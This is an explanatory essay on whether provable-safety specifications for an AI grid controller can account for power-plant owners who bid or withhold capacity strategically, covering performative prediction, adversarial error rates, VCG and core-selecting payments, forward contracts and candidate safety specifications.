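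risk(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A common response to changing data is to retrain. In each round, the operator picks the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ), the distribution produced when the current model θₜ is in use. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data it produces.

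Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The letters have their own meanings here:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the model changes by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss keeps the retrained model from moving far when the data shift.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change.

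Each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

### A certificate that fails on first use

Suppose an operator buys reserve to replace capacity that owners withdraw. The purchase takes plants out of the ordinary market, which gives the remaining owners more power over the price and more reason to withdraw capacity. In this example, owners withdraw 20 + 0.5r MW if the operator buys r MW.

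The operator starts with no reserve and, at each update, sets r to the withdrawals in its latest data. If its loss is half the squared gap between r and the withdrawals, γ and β are both 1, and ε is the slope of the owners' response. The condition holds for a slope of 0.5 but not for 1.2.

| Round | Slope 0.5: reserve bought (MW) | Withdrawn (MW) | Shortfall (MW) | Slope 1.2: reserve bought (MW) | Withdrawn (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
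|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 44 | 24 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 44 | 72.8 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 35 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 72.8 | 107.4 | 34.6 |

With a slope of 0.5, the reserve approaches 40 MW. With a slope of 1.2, the reserve never settles, and withdrawals grow until the owners have nothing left to withdraw.

After the first round, the operator could certify that 20 MW of reserve covers every withdrawal on record. The certificate would fail on first use, because owners would respond by withdrawing 30 MW. Retraining reduces the shortfall but never removes it, since each purchase covers only what owners did in the round before. An operator that started with 80 MW would see withdrawals of 60, then 50, then 45 MW, and would have enough reserve throughout. Starting with too much reserve and reducing it is therefore safer, if the operator has good reason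 to think the slope is well below 1.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it, and notes that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider the case where no model is in use. The distinction matters here because retraining changes nothing at 40 MW, yet owners withdraw twice as much as they would if the operator bought no reserve.

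An optimal point can be even less safe than a stable one. Suppose the operator adds a penalty of 5 to its loss for each megawatt withdrawn, because withdrawals raise prices. Retraining still leads to 40 MW because it treats withdrawals as fixed. But total loss is lowest at 30 MW, where owners withdraw 35 MW and the operator accepts a 5 MW shortage to discourage withdrawals.

Probabilistic guarantees have the same weakness. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, consider a decision that must satisfy a constraint with high probability when the decision itself affects the probabilities. Their method collects independent samples while one decision is in force, then chooses the best new decision that would have satisfied the constraint in every sample. When the decision is a single quantity, 299 samples are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the new decision violates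 the constraint at most 1 per cent of the time.

That result holds only for the environment that produced the samples. Suppose withdrawals vary by up to 6 MW above or below the formula's value, and the largest withdrawal in 299 hours sampled without reserve is 26 MW. The operator buys 26 MW of reserve and obtains the guarantee. With that reserve in place, withdrawals vary between 27 and 39 MW, so the reserve is too small in every hour.

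Zhu and Han prove that repeating the procedure with larger samples each time converges to a decision consistent with its own effects. The proof requires a constant, K, to be below 1, and K rises with the decision's influence on the environment. They recommend the method for adversarial settings because it needs no model of the participants. That is an advantage, but the proof still assumes their response is smooth and fairly weak, which nobody can verify without knowing something about them. Their experiment concerns filters that block harmful prompts to language models.

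### Responses that jump

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), another survey, points out that performative prediction assumes smoothness instead of modelling what participants want. Owners who maximise profit may not respond smoothly. In the four-unit example, raising the price cap even slightly above £185 makes firm A switch strategies, and the price jumps by about £85. No finite ε describes this response, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

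Power engineers call the wider problem decision-dependent uncertainty, but much of their work concerns other kinds of feedback. The dissertation *Planning and Operations with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty in Power Systems* covers charging for electric public transport and the risk of wildfires, which depends partly on how operators run the grid. *Solar prosumage under different pricing regimes* (2025) models German households with solar panels and batteries. It acknowledges that other participants would anticipate the households' behaviour and change their bids, but does not model this. Neither study tests a controller against owners who bid for profit, so the best evidence still comes from market records and simulations such as Pan and colleagues'.

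### An opponent who looks for errors

The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound in Dalrymple and colleagues depends on reason to believe that the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. To show from data alone that this error rate is below 0.001, at 95 per cent confidence, an operator needs 2,995 consecutive half-hours without an error, or about nine weeks.

Those nine weeks measure how often the model's errors arose while owners had no reason to look for them. Suppose the model is wrong only when a particular line is full and a particular plant is restarting, which used to happen in one half-hour in a thousand. An owner discovers that it profits from the error and can create these conditions in one half-hour in ten. The model is as accurate as before in any given state of the grid, but ε is now 0.1, so the guarantee for a single day falls from 95 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

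Strategic bidding is a harder problem than aggressive driving around self-driving cars, because a plant's owner may earn most in the hours when the controller is wrong. Aggressive drivers do not want a crash, and they are unlikely to seek out the junctions where the software performs worst. Where owners can profit from errors, the grid operator needs a limit on the errors an owner could deliberately cause, rather than an average error rate.

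Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on tests of AI systems, since an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The argument also applies to a world model that engineers have validated on past data. The paper adds that developers should assume conditions will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

Proponents of provable safety answer critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good answer, because an operator cannot monitor an assumption that nobody has written down. But asset owners can also use the written assumptions to find where the proof is weakest.

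### Should the operator publish the controller?

An owner with a copy of the controller could use the bilevel methods described earlier to search for profitable offers on its own computers, without submitting any suspicious offers. Failed proofs could be even more useful to the owner. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis calls for proof-checking software that returns counterexamples when a proof is invalid. For a grid controller, a counterexample might be a set of offers that causes a shortage, so the operator should keep it private until the fault is fixed.

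But keeping the controller secret gives limited protection. JP Morgan learned to predict California ISO's software partly by experimenting with its own offers. A company with many plants can run many experiments, while a small competitor or a university researcher can run few or none. Secrecy therefore tends to favour the firms with the most market power, and it leaves fewer people who might find and report a fault.

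Lucas gives another reason for openness. When a government changes policy without any announced pattern, people learn about the change slowly and respond unpredictably. If everyone understands the new rule, economists have some hope of forecasting the response. He concludes that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". The argument is persuasive about prediction, but a predictable response can still be harmful.

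Dalrymple's thesis proposes making the modelling and proof-checking tools public while letting companies keep the controllers they build proprietary. It also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. An operator could use one to show that a secret controller meets a public specification, although this requires substantial extra computation.

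A zero-knowledge proof would not reveal whether the world model allows for the owners' reactions. The operator should therefore publish the world model even if it keeps the controller secret. It should also prove security assuming that every owner has the controller's code, because a guarantee that relies on secrecy could fail if one employee moves to a trading firm. Publication might still cost customers money, since owners could find offers that are safe for the grid but expensive.

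### Including the reaction in the proof

The most direct remedy is to let the set of possible behaviours depend on the policy π. The verifier then has to show that the grid is safe for every behaviour d in D(π), instead of every d in a fixed set D.

In the reserve example, suppose the operator knows only that owners will withdraw at most 20 + sr MW. It needs r ≥ 20 + sr, which means r ≥ 20/(1 − s) if s is below 1. At the earlier price of £10 per megawatt each hour, the cost depends heavily on s:

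| Highest possible slope, s | Reserve needed (MW) | Cost (£ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 or more | No amount is enough | – |

The operator could estimate s from the first two rounds, which give exactly 0.5, but owners may react differently to larger purchases. The owners' physical capacity is a firmer limit. In the four-unit example, 100 MW of the operator's own capacity is enough even if any one firm withdraws everything it owns. Modelling the reaction therefore saves money only if the operator can show that s is below 0.8.

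### Monitors and fallback controllers

Dalrymple's thesis also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which doesn't require a complete proof in advance. Before each action, a verifier checks that a simple backup controller could very likely still return the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, using the recovery plan the verifier approved one step earlier. Since every approved action leaves a recovery plan, engineers can certify the whole architecture by induction.

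On a grid, resource owners can break the inductive step. If the recovery plan uses A2 and firm A withdraws A2 before the backup needs it, the plan fails even though the verifier made no mistake. The backup should therefore count only on resources that firms cannot withdraw, such as the operator's own batteries or, as a last resort, disconnecting customers. The backup also needs to act quickly, which many of the plants that AEMO directed to run in June 2022 could not do.

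The backup can also give firms an incentive to trigger it. If the normal price is £40/MWh and the backup pays £150/MWh for emergency power, a firm that sells 50 MW gains £5,500 an hour by causing the switch. The verifier therefore has to include the backup's prices as part of the policy.

A monitor also needs to identify why behaviour has changed. Withdrawals caused by the controller will recur whenever the operator switches it back on, whereas those caused by a cold week will end with the cold. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect changes in data that a model itself has caused. An operator could alternate between two controllers at random and compare the owners' behaviour under each, although owners who recognised the experiment could behave well until it ended.

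### Trials and renewed certificates

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) distinguishes between updating a model and deploying it, because only deployment changes the data. No amount of retraining in a laboratory will show an operator how owners will react to a controller, so the operator needs some kind of live trial.

Small trials limit the damage, but they can also fail to show how participants would adapt to the controller at full scale. If the controller manages only one district, owners have little to gain from studying it. The small firms in Texas bid crudely, probably because so little money was at stake, and large firms might be just as indifferent to a trial with similarly small stakes.

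Short trials can mislead because participants may take time to adapt. *Performative prediction in a stateful world* notes that Perdomo and colleagues leave out this delay by assuming that the data depend only on the model currently in use. Suppose the operator buys 30 MW of reserve, and owners initially withdraw 20 MW, then close a fifth of the remaining gap to 35 MW each month. Withdrawals reach 28.9 MW after four months and 30.1 MW after five. A four-month trial would find no shortage, but a month later withdrawals would exceed the reserve and the grid would become insecure.

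Certificates should therefore expire. An operator could set a fixed expiry date and also cancel the certificate as soon as owners act outside the certified set. The fixed date helps only if owners adapt more slowly than the operator renews the certificate. Lucas warned against counting on slow adaptation, since some policies, such as a tax announced as temporary, change people's behaviour at once.

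Each renewed certificate also covers a new controller, to which owners can adapt again. The shortfall halves at every renewal if the slope is 0.5, but grows by a fifth if the slope is 1.2. In the second case, renewing more often makes the shortfall grow faster, so the operator has to change what owners earn by withdrawing.

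## Can market rules make honest bidding the most profitable choice?

Changing how the market pays owners is the most direct way to change what they earn from a false offer. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if every participant does best by reporting its true costs and capacity. In the strongest version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other firms do. In a weaker version, honesty is best on average when the other firms are honest too. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) uses an approximate form, in which a participant may gain from lying, but by no more than a small amount, ε, on average.

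Uniform pricing meets the definition only for small firms. *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (2026) proves that a generator too small to move the price cannot gain by changing its offer slightly. The proof does not cover a generator that sets the price, such as firm A when it overprices A2. *Simplifying Preference Elicitation in Local Energy Markets* (2025) notes that such gains shrink as a market grows and its participants lose market power. Uniform pricing therefore works worst when few firms can meet demand, which is also when a false declaration does the most damage.

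### Paying each firm for what it adds

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, named after three economists, gives each firm the cost that its absence would impose on everyone else:

payment to firm i = J₋ᵢ − (J − Oᵢ).

Here J is the lowest total cost of meeting demand, J₋ᵢ is the lowest total cost without firm i, and Oᵢ is the amount firm i bid for its own output. The bracket is the cost of everyone else's output when firm i takes part.

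Sometimes the grid cannot meet demand without a particular firm, so the formula must include a cost for unserved demand. Suppose this is £1,000/MWh. Without firm A in the four-unit example, B and P produce 110 MW for £6,800 and the missing 40 MW costs £40,000, a total of £46,800. With A, the others' costs are £1,800, so A receives the difference, £45,000. Without B, the others' costs are £7,800 instead of £2,400, so B receives £5,400. P sells nothing and receives nothing. The operator pays £50,400 in total, compared with £6,000 at the honest uniform price.

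Firm A's profit is J₋ᵢ minus the true total cost of the schedule its offer produces. The firm cannot influence J₋ᵢ, and an honest offer leads the operator to minimise that cost, so no other offer earns the firm more. Sessa, Walton and Kamgarpour (2016) applied this argument to Switzerland's reserve auctions in *Exploring the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism for Electricity Markets* and showed that it holds for a very general class of constraints.

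The same argument applies to withheld capacity. If firm A declares A2 unavailable, P replaces it and total running costs rise from £4,200 to £6,000. Firm A's profit falls by the same £1,800. The operator still needs non-delivery penalties to deal with overstated capacity.

### Why the payments are so large

Most of the bill comes from firm A's pivotal position, as a change of ownership or a new competitor shows:

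| | Paid for A1 and A2 (£ per hour) | Paid to firm B (£ per hour) | Total (£ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price, honest offers | 3,600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| VCG | 45,000 | 5,400 | 50,400 |
| VCG, with separate owners for A1 and A2 | 8,400 | 5,400 | 13,800 |
| VCG, with a new rival offering 60 MW at £45/MWh | 5,700 | 2,650 | 8,350 |

The new rival would save customers about £42,000 an hour. But it would sell nothing in this hour, so it would receive no VCG payment to finance building it. The bill also depends on the assumed cost of unserved demand, and each £1,000/MWh increase in that cost adds £40,000 to firm A's payment.

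An operator could subtract a charge from firm A's payment without weakening its incentive to bid honestly, as long as the charge did not depend on firm A's offer. But if the charge were too high, the firm would leave. Karaca and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets*, point out that the version used here has the lowest total payment that ensures no firm loses money by taking part.

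Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that rules of this family are the only ones that make honesty dominant and always choose the efficient outcome. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to more restricted sets of possible preferences. An operator that wants a smaller bill therefore has to give up some honesty, some efficiency, or voluntary participation.

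### When buyers bid too

If customers also submit offers, the operator may pay sellers more than it collects from buyers. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one buyer and one seller who do not know each other's valuations. It proves that if the possible valuations overlap, no market rule can keep both sides honest, leave them free to refuse, and complete every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. The result also covers rules that do not ask for honest reports, because a mechanism with honest reporting can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium.

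Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere between £0 and £100/MWh. The subsidy must then average at least £17 for each potential megawatt-hour, which equals the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best rule completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least £25/MWh.

The unavoidable loss is less discouraging for a large market than for a congested area with one seller. Gresik and Satterthwaite found in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that it shrinks as more traders join. For a small network, however, Karaca and Kamgarpour calculated a deficit of $34.80 under VCG and a surplus of $2.80 under nodal pricing.

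### Collusion and invented bidders

The proof that VCG makes honest bidding the most profitable choice assumes that each firm acts alone. If A1 and A2 have separate owners, A2's owner could agree to declare its unit unavailable. A2's owner would give up £1,800 of profit, but A1's payment would rise from £5,400 to £42,000, more than enough to compensate A2's owner. Withholding, which VCG makes unprofitable for a single firm, would then be very profitable for the two firms together, and the grid would lose its N-1 security.

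A single firm can also pose as several bidders. In an example from Sessa and colleagues, an operator needs 800 MW, and one plant offers all of it for 40,000 Swiss francs. Four new bidders then offer 200 MW each at a price of zero. Without any one of them, the operator would have to accept the 40,000-franc offer, so each receives 40,000 francs. All four could be the same company, whose true costs were too high to win with an honest bid.

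In *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, Karaca, Sessa and colleagues (2017) identified the exact condition that prevents these schemes, which is that the amount a firm saves the operator never increases when other firms join. The false bidders violate this condition because each offer is useless without the other three. Markets with simple constraints and rising marginal costs satisfy it, but those with network limits generally do not.

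Karaca and Kamgarpour therefore propose core-selecting payments. These are payments under which the operator and some of the firms could not all do better by excluding the rest. From the possible payments, their rule picks those that minimise the firms' combined gains from lying. They tested it on bids from one Swiss reserve auction in 2014:

| Payment rule | Total (million Swiss francs) |
|---|---|
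| Accepted bids | 2.293 |
| Core-selecting | 2.437 |
| VCG | 2.529 |

VCG would have cost only about 10 per cent more than the accepted bids, so payments can be moderate when many plants compete. But those bids came from an auction that paid firms what they asked, so firms probably asked for more than their costs. The comparison therefore does not show what customers would have paid if every firm had bid honestly.

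"Coalition-proof" here refers only to protection against false identities and collusion among firms that would have lost with honest bids. In the four-unit example, the VCG payments already meet the core condition, so a core-selecting rule would still pay firm A £45,000. Firm P could also raise its offer to £150 at no cost to itself, which would increase the payment to B from £5,400 to £7,900.

Hobbs, Rothkopf and colleagues (2000) simulated a VCG auction for PJM in *Evaluation of a Truthful Revelation Auction in the Context of Energy Markets*. They warned of revenue shortfalls and collusion between suppliers and consumers. They also warned that honest offers reveal a firm's costs, which others might use against it later, and that the operator might cheat. For example, the operator could invent a 40 MW plant offering at £150/MWh. The plant would never run, but the payment to firm A would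 fall from £45,000 to £11,000.

Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, concluded that research has limited value if it keeps honest bidding a dominant strategy but compromises on the other practical issues. This conclusion is reasonable for a grid with pivotal firms, though VCG remains useful as a benchmark for other rules.

### Costs that change with time and other markets

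The proof also assumes that a firm's profit is its payment minus its production cost. That is untrue of firms with related positions in other markets, as in FERC's cases against Constellation and Barclays. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility* considers companies that both buy power a day ahead and produce it in real time, which can give them a reason to understate demand.

A battery's owner may have no single honest cost to report, because the value of stored energy depends on other firms' future offers. The same firms also bid in the same market every day, so a firm may accept a low profit today to keep a collusive arrangement going.

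Changing forecasts weaken the guarantee even for small firms. *Ramping Procurement* proves only that, when generators bid without knowing future demand, no other bidding policy earns more than honest bidding in every possible case. A dishonest policy could still earn more on average. *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026) describes a mechanism in which producers report a forecast first and their actual output later, and are paid according to their effect on system costs. This could suit a slow-starting unit like the one at Huntly, but the mechanism remains open to collusion.

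VCG can include start-up costs, but the proof that it makes honest bidding most profitable requires the operator to find the cheapest schedule exactly. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, explain that this makes VCG computationally infeasible for complex problems. Operators normally stop their software when the schedule is close to optimal, so a firm might profit from a dishonest offer that leads the software to a cheaper schedule. The most it can gain is the difference between the true cost of the schedule found with an honest offer and the lowest possible cost. If total costs are £1 million an hour and the software stops within 0.1 per cent of the optimum, the limit is about £1,000 an hour, which is small for the market but may be a lot for one plant.

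### Contracts signed in advance

Forward contracts can discourage withholding without changing the auction. The table shows what firm A gains by raising the market price from £40 to £100 if it has already sold some of its output at a fixed £40/MWh:

| Sold in advance (MW) | Gain from overpricing A2 (£ per hour) | Gain from declaring A2 unavailable (£ per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,400 | 3,600 |
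| 60 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | −1,800 |
| 100 | −600 | −2,400 |

When firm A has sold 90 MW, the false declaration costs it the same £1,800 as under VCG, because it has to buy replacement power at £100/MWh instead of producing it at £40/MWh. Customers pay £40/MWh for those 90 MW instead of £500/MWh.

Firms may sign such contracts even though they reduce profits. *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (Allaz and Vila, 1993) models two producers who can sell in advance. Both do, and both earn less than they would without a forward market. Suppose each producer has a cost of £30/MWh, and demand falls by 1 MW for every £1/MWh rise in price, reaching zero at £130/MWh. The price is about £63/MWh without forward trading and £50/MWh with one round. With many rounds, it approaches the competitive level of £30/MWh.

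These results require producers to see each other's contracts, and many real contracts are private. Bushnell extended the model to several firms with rising costs and found that supplier concentration matters more when firms have forward contracts. In the example, going from two producers to four reduces the markup by 40 per cent without forward trading and by 71 per cent with it.

A pivotal firm can also demand a high contract price, so customers need to buy early enough for a competitor to build a plant. Contracts also do not discourage schemes aimed at other payments. InterGen had already sold its evening output when it sent false shutdown notices to collect money from the British operator.

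### Cost-based offers, penalties and new capacity

A regulator can require every plant to offer power at its audited cost. This would stop firm A from asking £100 for A2, but the firm could still earn £4,800 by declaring A2 unavailable, or £6,540 by declaring only 29 MW. Cost-based offers therefore work best alongside contracts or penalties that remove the gain from withdrawing capacity. The firm would still profit from cutting its costs if audits lagged behind the savings. Cost-based offers are a poor fit for batteries and hydroelectric plants.

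Capacity obligations pay owners in advance to keep plants available and charge them when the plants are unavailable. The charge can apply whatever the reason, so the operator does not have to prove that a fault was false. A penalty of £90/MW for each hour would cancel the £3,600 gain from withdrawing all 40 MW of A2. Firm A could still gain £4,350 by declaring only 29 MW, because the penalty on the missing 11 MW would be just £990. Preventing this would take an hourly penalty of about £485/MW. An honest owner whose plant fails one hour in twenty would then pay an average of £24/MW for every hour of the year, and would want at least that much in advance.

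More competitors reduce the market power that makes manipulation profitable. With the new 60 MW rival, the most firm A can earn by overpricing falls from about £6,600 to £2,400. The grid also stays N-1 secure if firm A withdraws A2. A 60 MW line to a region with spare power at £45/MWh would have much the same effect, as long as the line was not already full and the operator planned for its failure. Someone has to pay for the plant or line, but either would protect the grid against real breakdowns as well as faked ones.

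### What a verifier could check

Karaca and Kamgarpour show that under any core-selecting rule, a firm acting alone cannot gain more by lying than the difference between its VCG profit and the profit it would earn by bidding honestly under the actual rule. A verifier could calculate this limit for ordinary markets. Nodal pricing is core-selecting if offers and network constraints are convex, and the uniform price in the four-unit example is also core-selecting.

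With a price cap of £150, the calculation should value unserved demand at £150/MWh. The limits are then:

| Firm | Honest earnings (£ per hour) | Proven limit on earnings (£ per hour) | Most it can earn (£ per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 8,600 | About 6,600 |
| B | 600 | 3,600 | About 3,500 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The £8,600 limit is much closer to firm A's true maximum than the crude £12,200 calculated earlier. The verifier can also check a limit without relying on the dispatch software. Any workable schedule without firm A gives an upper limit on J₋ᵢ, and any valid solution of the dual problem gives a lower limit on J. Subtracting the second limit from the first gives an upper limit on earnings, even if neither solution is optimal.

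The inputs are harder to trust because the limit depends on firm A's true capacity and costs, which the operator does not know. If the operator assumes only that A's running costs are not negative, the limit rises to £11,300. The limit also depends on the other firms' offers, so if P asks £150, it becomes £11,100 at firm A's true costs. A verifier would need to check every set of offers that rivals might submit, and its result would not apply to firms acting together.

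Computing time may also be a constraint. Karaca and Kamgarpour solved the Swiss auction in 8 seconds, but calculating VCG payments took 581 seconds because the software had to solve the auction again without each bidder in turn. The core-selecting payments took 659 seconds. Both calculations are fast enough for a weekly auction but too slow for five-minute dispatch, unless the operator runs many of the calculations at once.

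Limiting a firm's earnings does not by itself protect the grid. Firm P neither gains nor loses by lying in an ordinary hour. If it declares its plant unavailable, it still earns nothing, but spare capacity falls from 60 to 10 MW. An incentive-compatible rule makes honesty at least as profitable as lying, whereas N-1 security requires P to have a positive reason to stay available. The operator therefore has to pay for reserve separately or include it in the auction. But a 60 MW reserve requirement makes every firm pivotal, so VCG payments would again depend on the value the operator assigns to a shortage.

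## Should a grid safety specification cover economic manipulation?

A grid can stay secure while a pivotal firm more than doubles the price. It can also run short of reserve even when the auction gives bidders no reason to lie. Whoever writes the safety specification therefore has to decide whether it should guarantee security, reasonable prices or both.

### Four candidate specifications

Let K be the true capacity of each plant, including any the operator owns, and let a be the capacity declared available. A schedule is secure for a if it serves all demand within the network's limits and the capacity in a could still do so after the loss of any one unit or line. The controller chooses the schedule π(a).

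| Specification | In logic | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Declared capacity | For every a: if some schedule is secure for a, then π(a) is secure for a | The controller finds a secure schedule whenever the declarations allow one |
| Withdrawal | For every w in W: π(K − w) is secure for K − w | The grid stays secure after any withdrawal within a stated bound, W |
| Misreporting | The withdrawal specification holds, and for every firm i, every report rᵢ and all rivals' reports: profitᵢ(rᵢ) − profitᵢ(truth) ≤ δ | In addition, no firm gains more than δ by misreporting |
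| Cost | The misreporting specification holds, and for all reports r: cost(r) ≤ C | In addition, customers never pay more than C |

If firm A in the four-unit example declares A2 unavailable, no secure schedule exists, so the controller meets the declared-capacity specification whatever it does. With W set at 40 MW in total, the withdrawal specification fails until the operator has 40 MW of its own. If firm A overprices A2 instead, no capacity is missing and the grid meets both specifications.

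Uniform pricing would fail the misreporting specification for any δ below £5,400 an hour, which is what firm A gains by overpricing when its rivals are honest. If P asks £150, the gain rises to about £9,900. Computer scientists call this kind of specification a hyperproperty, because it compares two courses of events, one with the false report and one without. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications of this form.

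They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that there is nothing to gain from optimising further. For example, a specification could require that customers pay no more than C, but not that they pay as little as possible.

Limiting misreporting does not by itself limit cost. Under VCG payments, no firm can gain by lying, yet the bill is £50,400 an hour. Limiting cost can also weaken security. A price cap of £50/MWh would hold the hourly bill to £7,500, but P would withdraw 50 MW, more than the 40 MW the proof allows for.

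### California and Australia under each specification

A system is verified before it operates, so a specification catches a harm if the verifier would reject a system in which that harm could happen. This works only if the world model includes the conduct that causes the harm as a possibility.

| Harm | Declared capacity | Withdrawal | Misreporting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High offers from Californian plants, summer 2000 | No | No | Yes, if the verifier knows the plants' costs | Yes |
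| Nearly 2,600 MW unexplained in California, June 2000 | No | Yes, if W is large enough | Yes, if the plants could have run | Yes, through the price |
| Enron's sales of reserves it did not have | No | Yes, if W includes reserves that never arrive | Yes | Only if the bill passes C |
| Enron's circular schedules | No | No | Yes, if reports include schedules | Only if the bill passes C |
| Australia's hour beyond the secure limit, 13 June 2022 | No | Yes, if W is large and allows for short notice | Only if declining to offer counts as misreporting | No |
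| Australian owners' optimistic fuel forecasts | No | Yes, if W includes missing fuel | Only if the owners gained | No |
| A$205 million in Australian compensation and reserve claims | No | No | No | Yes, if C includes these payments |

The declared-capacity specification catches none of them. The withdrawal specification would have caught the main physical dangers, but only with a very large W. Australian owners held back up to 3,000 MW on 13 June 2022 and up to 11,000 MW on 21 June. At the £10 per megawatt per hour assumed in the earlier examples, standby capacity would cost about £260 million a year to cover 3,000 MW and about £960 million to cover 11,000 MW.

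W also has to specify how much notice owners give. On 13 June, many of the plants AEMO directed took almost an hour to start increasing output. A reserve that takes an hour to start could cover a withdrawal announced the day before, but not one announced five minutes ahead.

The cost specification would have caught most of California's overpayment, but choosing C is difficult. A fixed limit would also be exceeded in a real scarcity, without any manipulation. A limit relative to the competitive price avoids this but depends on disputed estimates. In August 2000 the average price was $166/MWh. Joskow and Kahn estimated a competitive price of $105 with emission permits and $87 without. A limit 60 per cent above the estimate would be $168 or $139, so the average price would exceed it only if the regulator did not accept the permits as a cost.

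### The case for physical limits only

The argument for a purely physical specification is that a specification should use measurable terms, that the verifier should be able to prove the system meets it, and that regulators can deal with whatever it leaves out.

Instruments can measure voltage and line flow, but a firm's gain from misreporting depends on its private costs and contracts. A physical specification also avoids the need to define manipulation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can often define safety for a whole system even when they cannot define correct behaviour for one of its parts. For example, they can specify a safe journey for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognise every object correctly. Similarly, they can specify that a grid must serve all demand without defining correct behaviour for each of its parts.

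But customers' bills are among the best-measured quantities in the industry, so measurement problems don't rule out a fixed limit on the bill, though they do rule out an exact limit on misreporting. Physical specifications face measurement problems too, because no meter shows what an idle plant could produce. They should therefore rely on capacity the operator has tested or controls.

The premise about proof is stronger. Current software can fail to find a firm's best strategy on a large network, while checking a set of withdrawals needs only the physical model. A verifier could still prove a looser limit on the gain from misreporting. The £8,600 limit on firm A's earnings implies that the firm can gain at most £7,400 when its rivals are honest, compared with a true maximum of £5,400. But limits on individual firms do little to bound what a group could gain together, and twenty firms can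 form more than a million groups.

The strongest argument for leaving the rest to regulators is that a firm can repay an overcharge, but nobody can reverse a blackout. Repayment is often late or incomplete, though. California's refund period excluded most of the summer of 2000, and American Efficient filed for bankruptcy owing far more than it had. These failures are a better reason to strengthen enforcement than to put prices into a proof, because the verifier would need the same private information that regulators struggle to obtain.

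The regulator is a poor substitute for the proof when the controller's own payment rules cause the harm. In the August 2024 revision of the thesis, Dalrymple says that specifications should focus particularly on harm caused "from within the system itself". A premium that rewards Firm A's false declaration is part of the controller's policy, even though the declaration comes from outside the controller. The operator can test that premium before deployment, as California ISO could have tested its make-whole payments.

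### The case for a wider specification

The main argument for a wider specification is that strategic withdrawals of capacity cause physical shortages. One reply is that a bound on withdrawals already covers missing capacity, whatever the reason for it.

That reply is right about what to promise, but economics still matters in choosing W. Mechanical failures are mostly independent. If ten plants each fail 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are out together is about one in ten trillion. But a price cap below their running costs can make all ten withdraw on the same afternoon, so a W based on breakdown records would be far too small.

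The definition of guaranteed safety requires the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. Supporters of a wider specification can also cite this requirement, but a narrower specification makes fewer effects relevant. The model must therefore cover withdrawals in either case, but customers' bills only if the specification limits those bills.

A better argument comes from another part of the definition, under which the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. Customers may well care if their bills double. Dalrymple and colleagues already include economic terms in one example, in which an AI system managing a data centre must allocate computing power according to business agreements and legal limits.

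However, the data-centre controller can meet those agreements through its own actions, whereas a grid controller cannot make firm A ask a fair price. A precise limit also gives firms a target. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises against it, and firm A's £60 offer, just inside the conduct threshold, is a small example. The wider specification is therefore desirable as a goal, but much of it is beyond what the controller can guarantee.

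### Would the grid pass ARIA's own tests?

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists seven criteria that a suitable early application would probably meet. Two of them bear directly on strategic firms.

An application should be "known in principle", meaning that its main difficulty should be something like a large number of moving parts, rather than a lack of scientific consensus or trouble obtaining detailed measurements. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that it should not be too sensitive to initial conditions to predict. These criteria cannot be meant very strictly, because the thesis lists weather prediction and epidemiology as possible applications. Weather is notoriously sensitive to initial conditions, and epidemiology depends on how people behave.

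The physical grid meets both criteria. Economists also broadly agree that pivotal firms can raise prices, but they disagreed for years about how much firms did so in California, largely because they lacked data on outages and costs. A grid with strategic firms therefore fails the measurement part of "known in principle" if the specification limits profit or overpricing. It passes if the specification limits only the effect of withdrawals, because the operator then mainly needs to know who owns each plant and how much it can produce.

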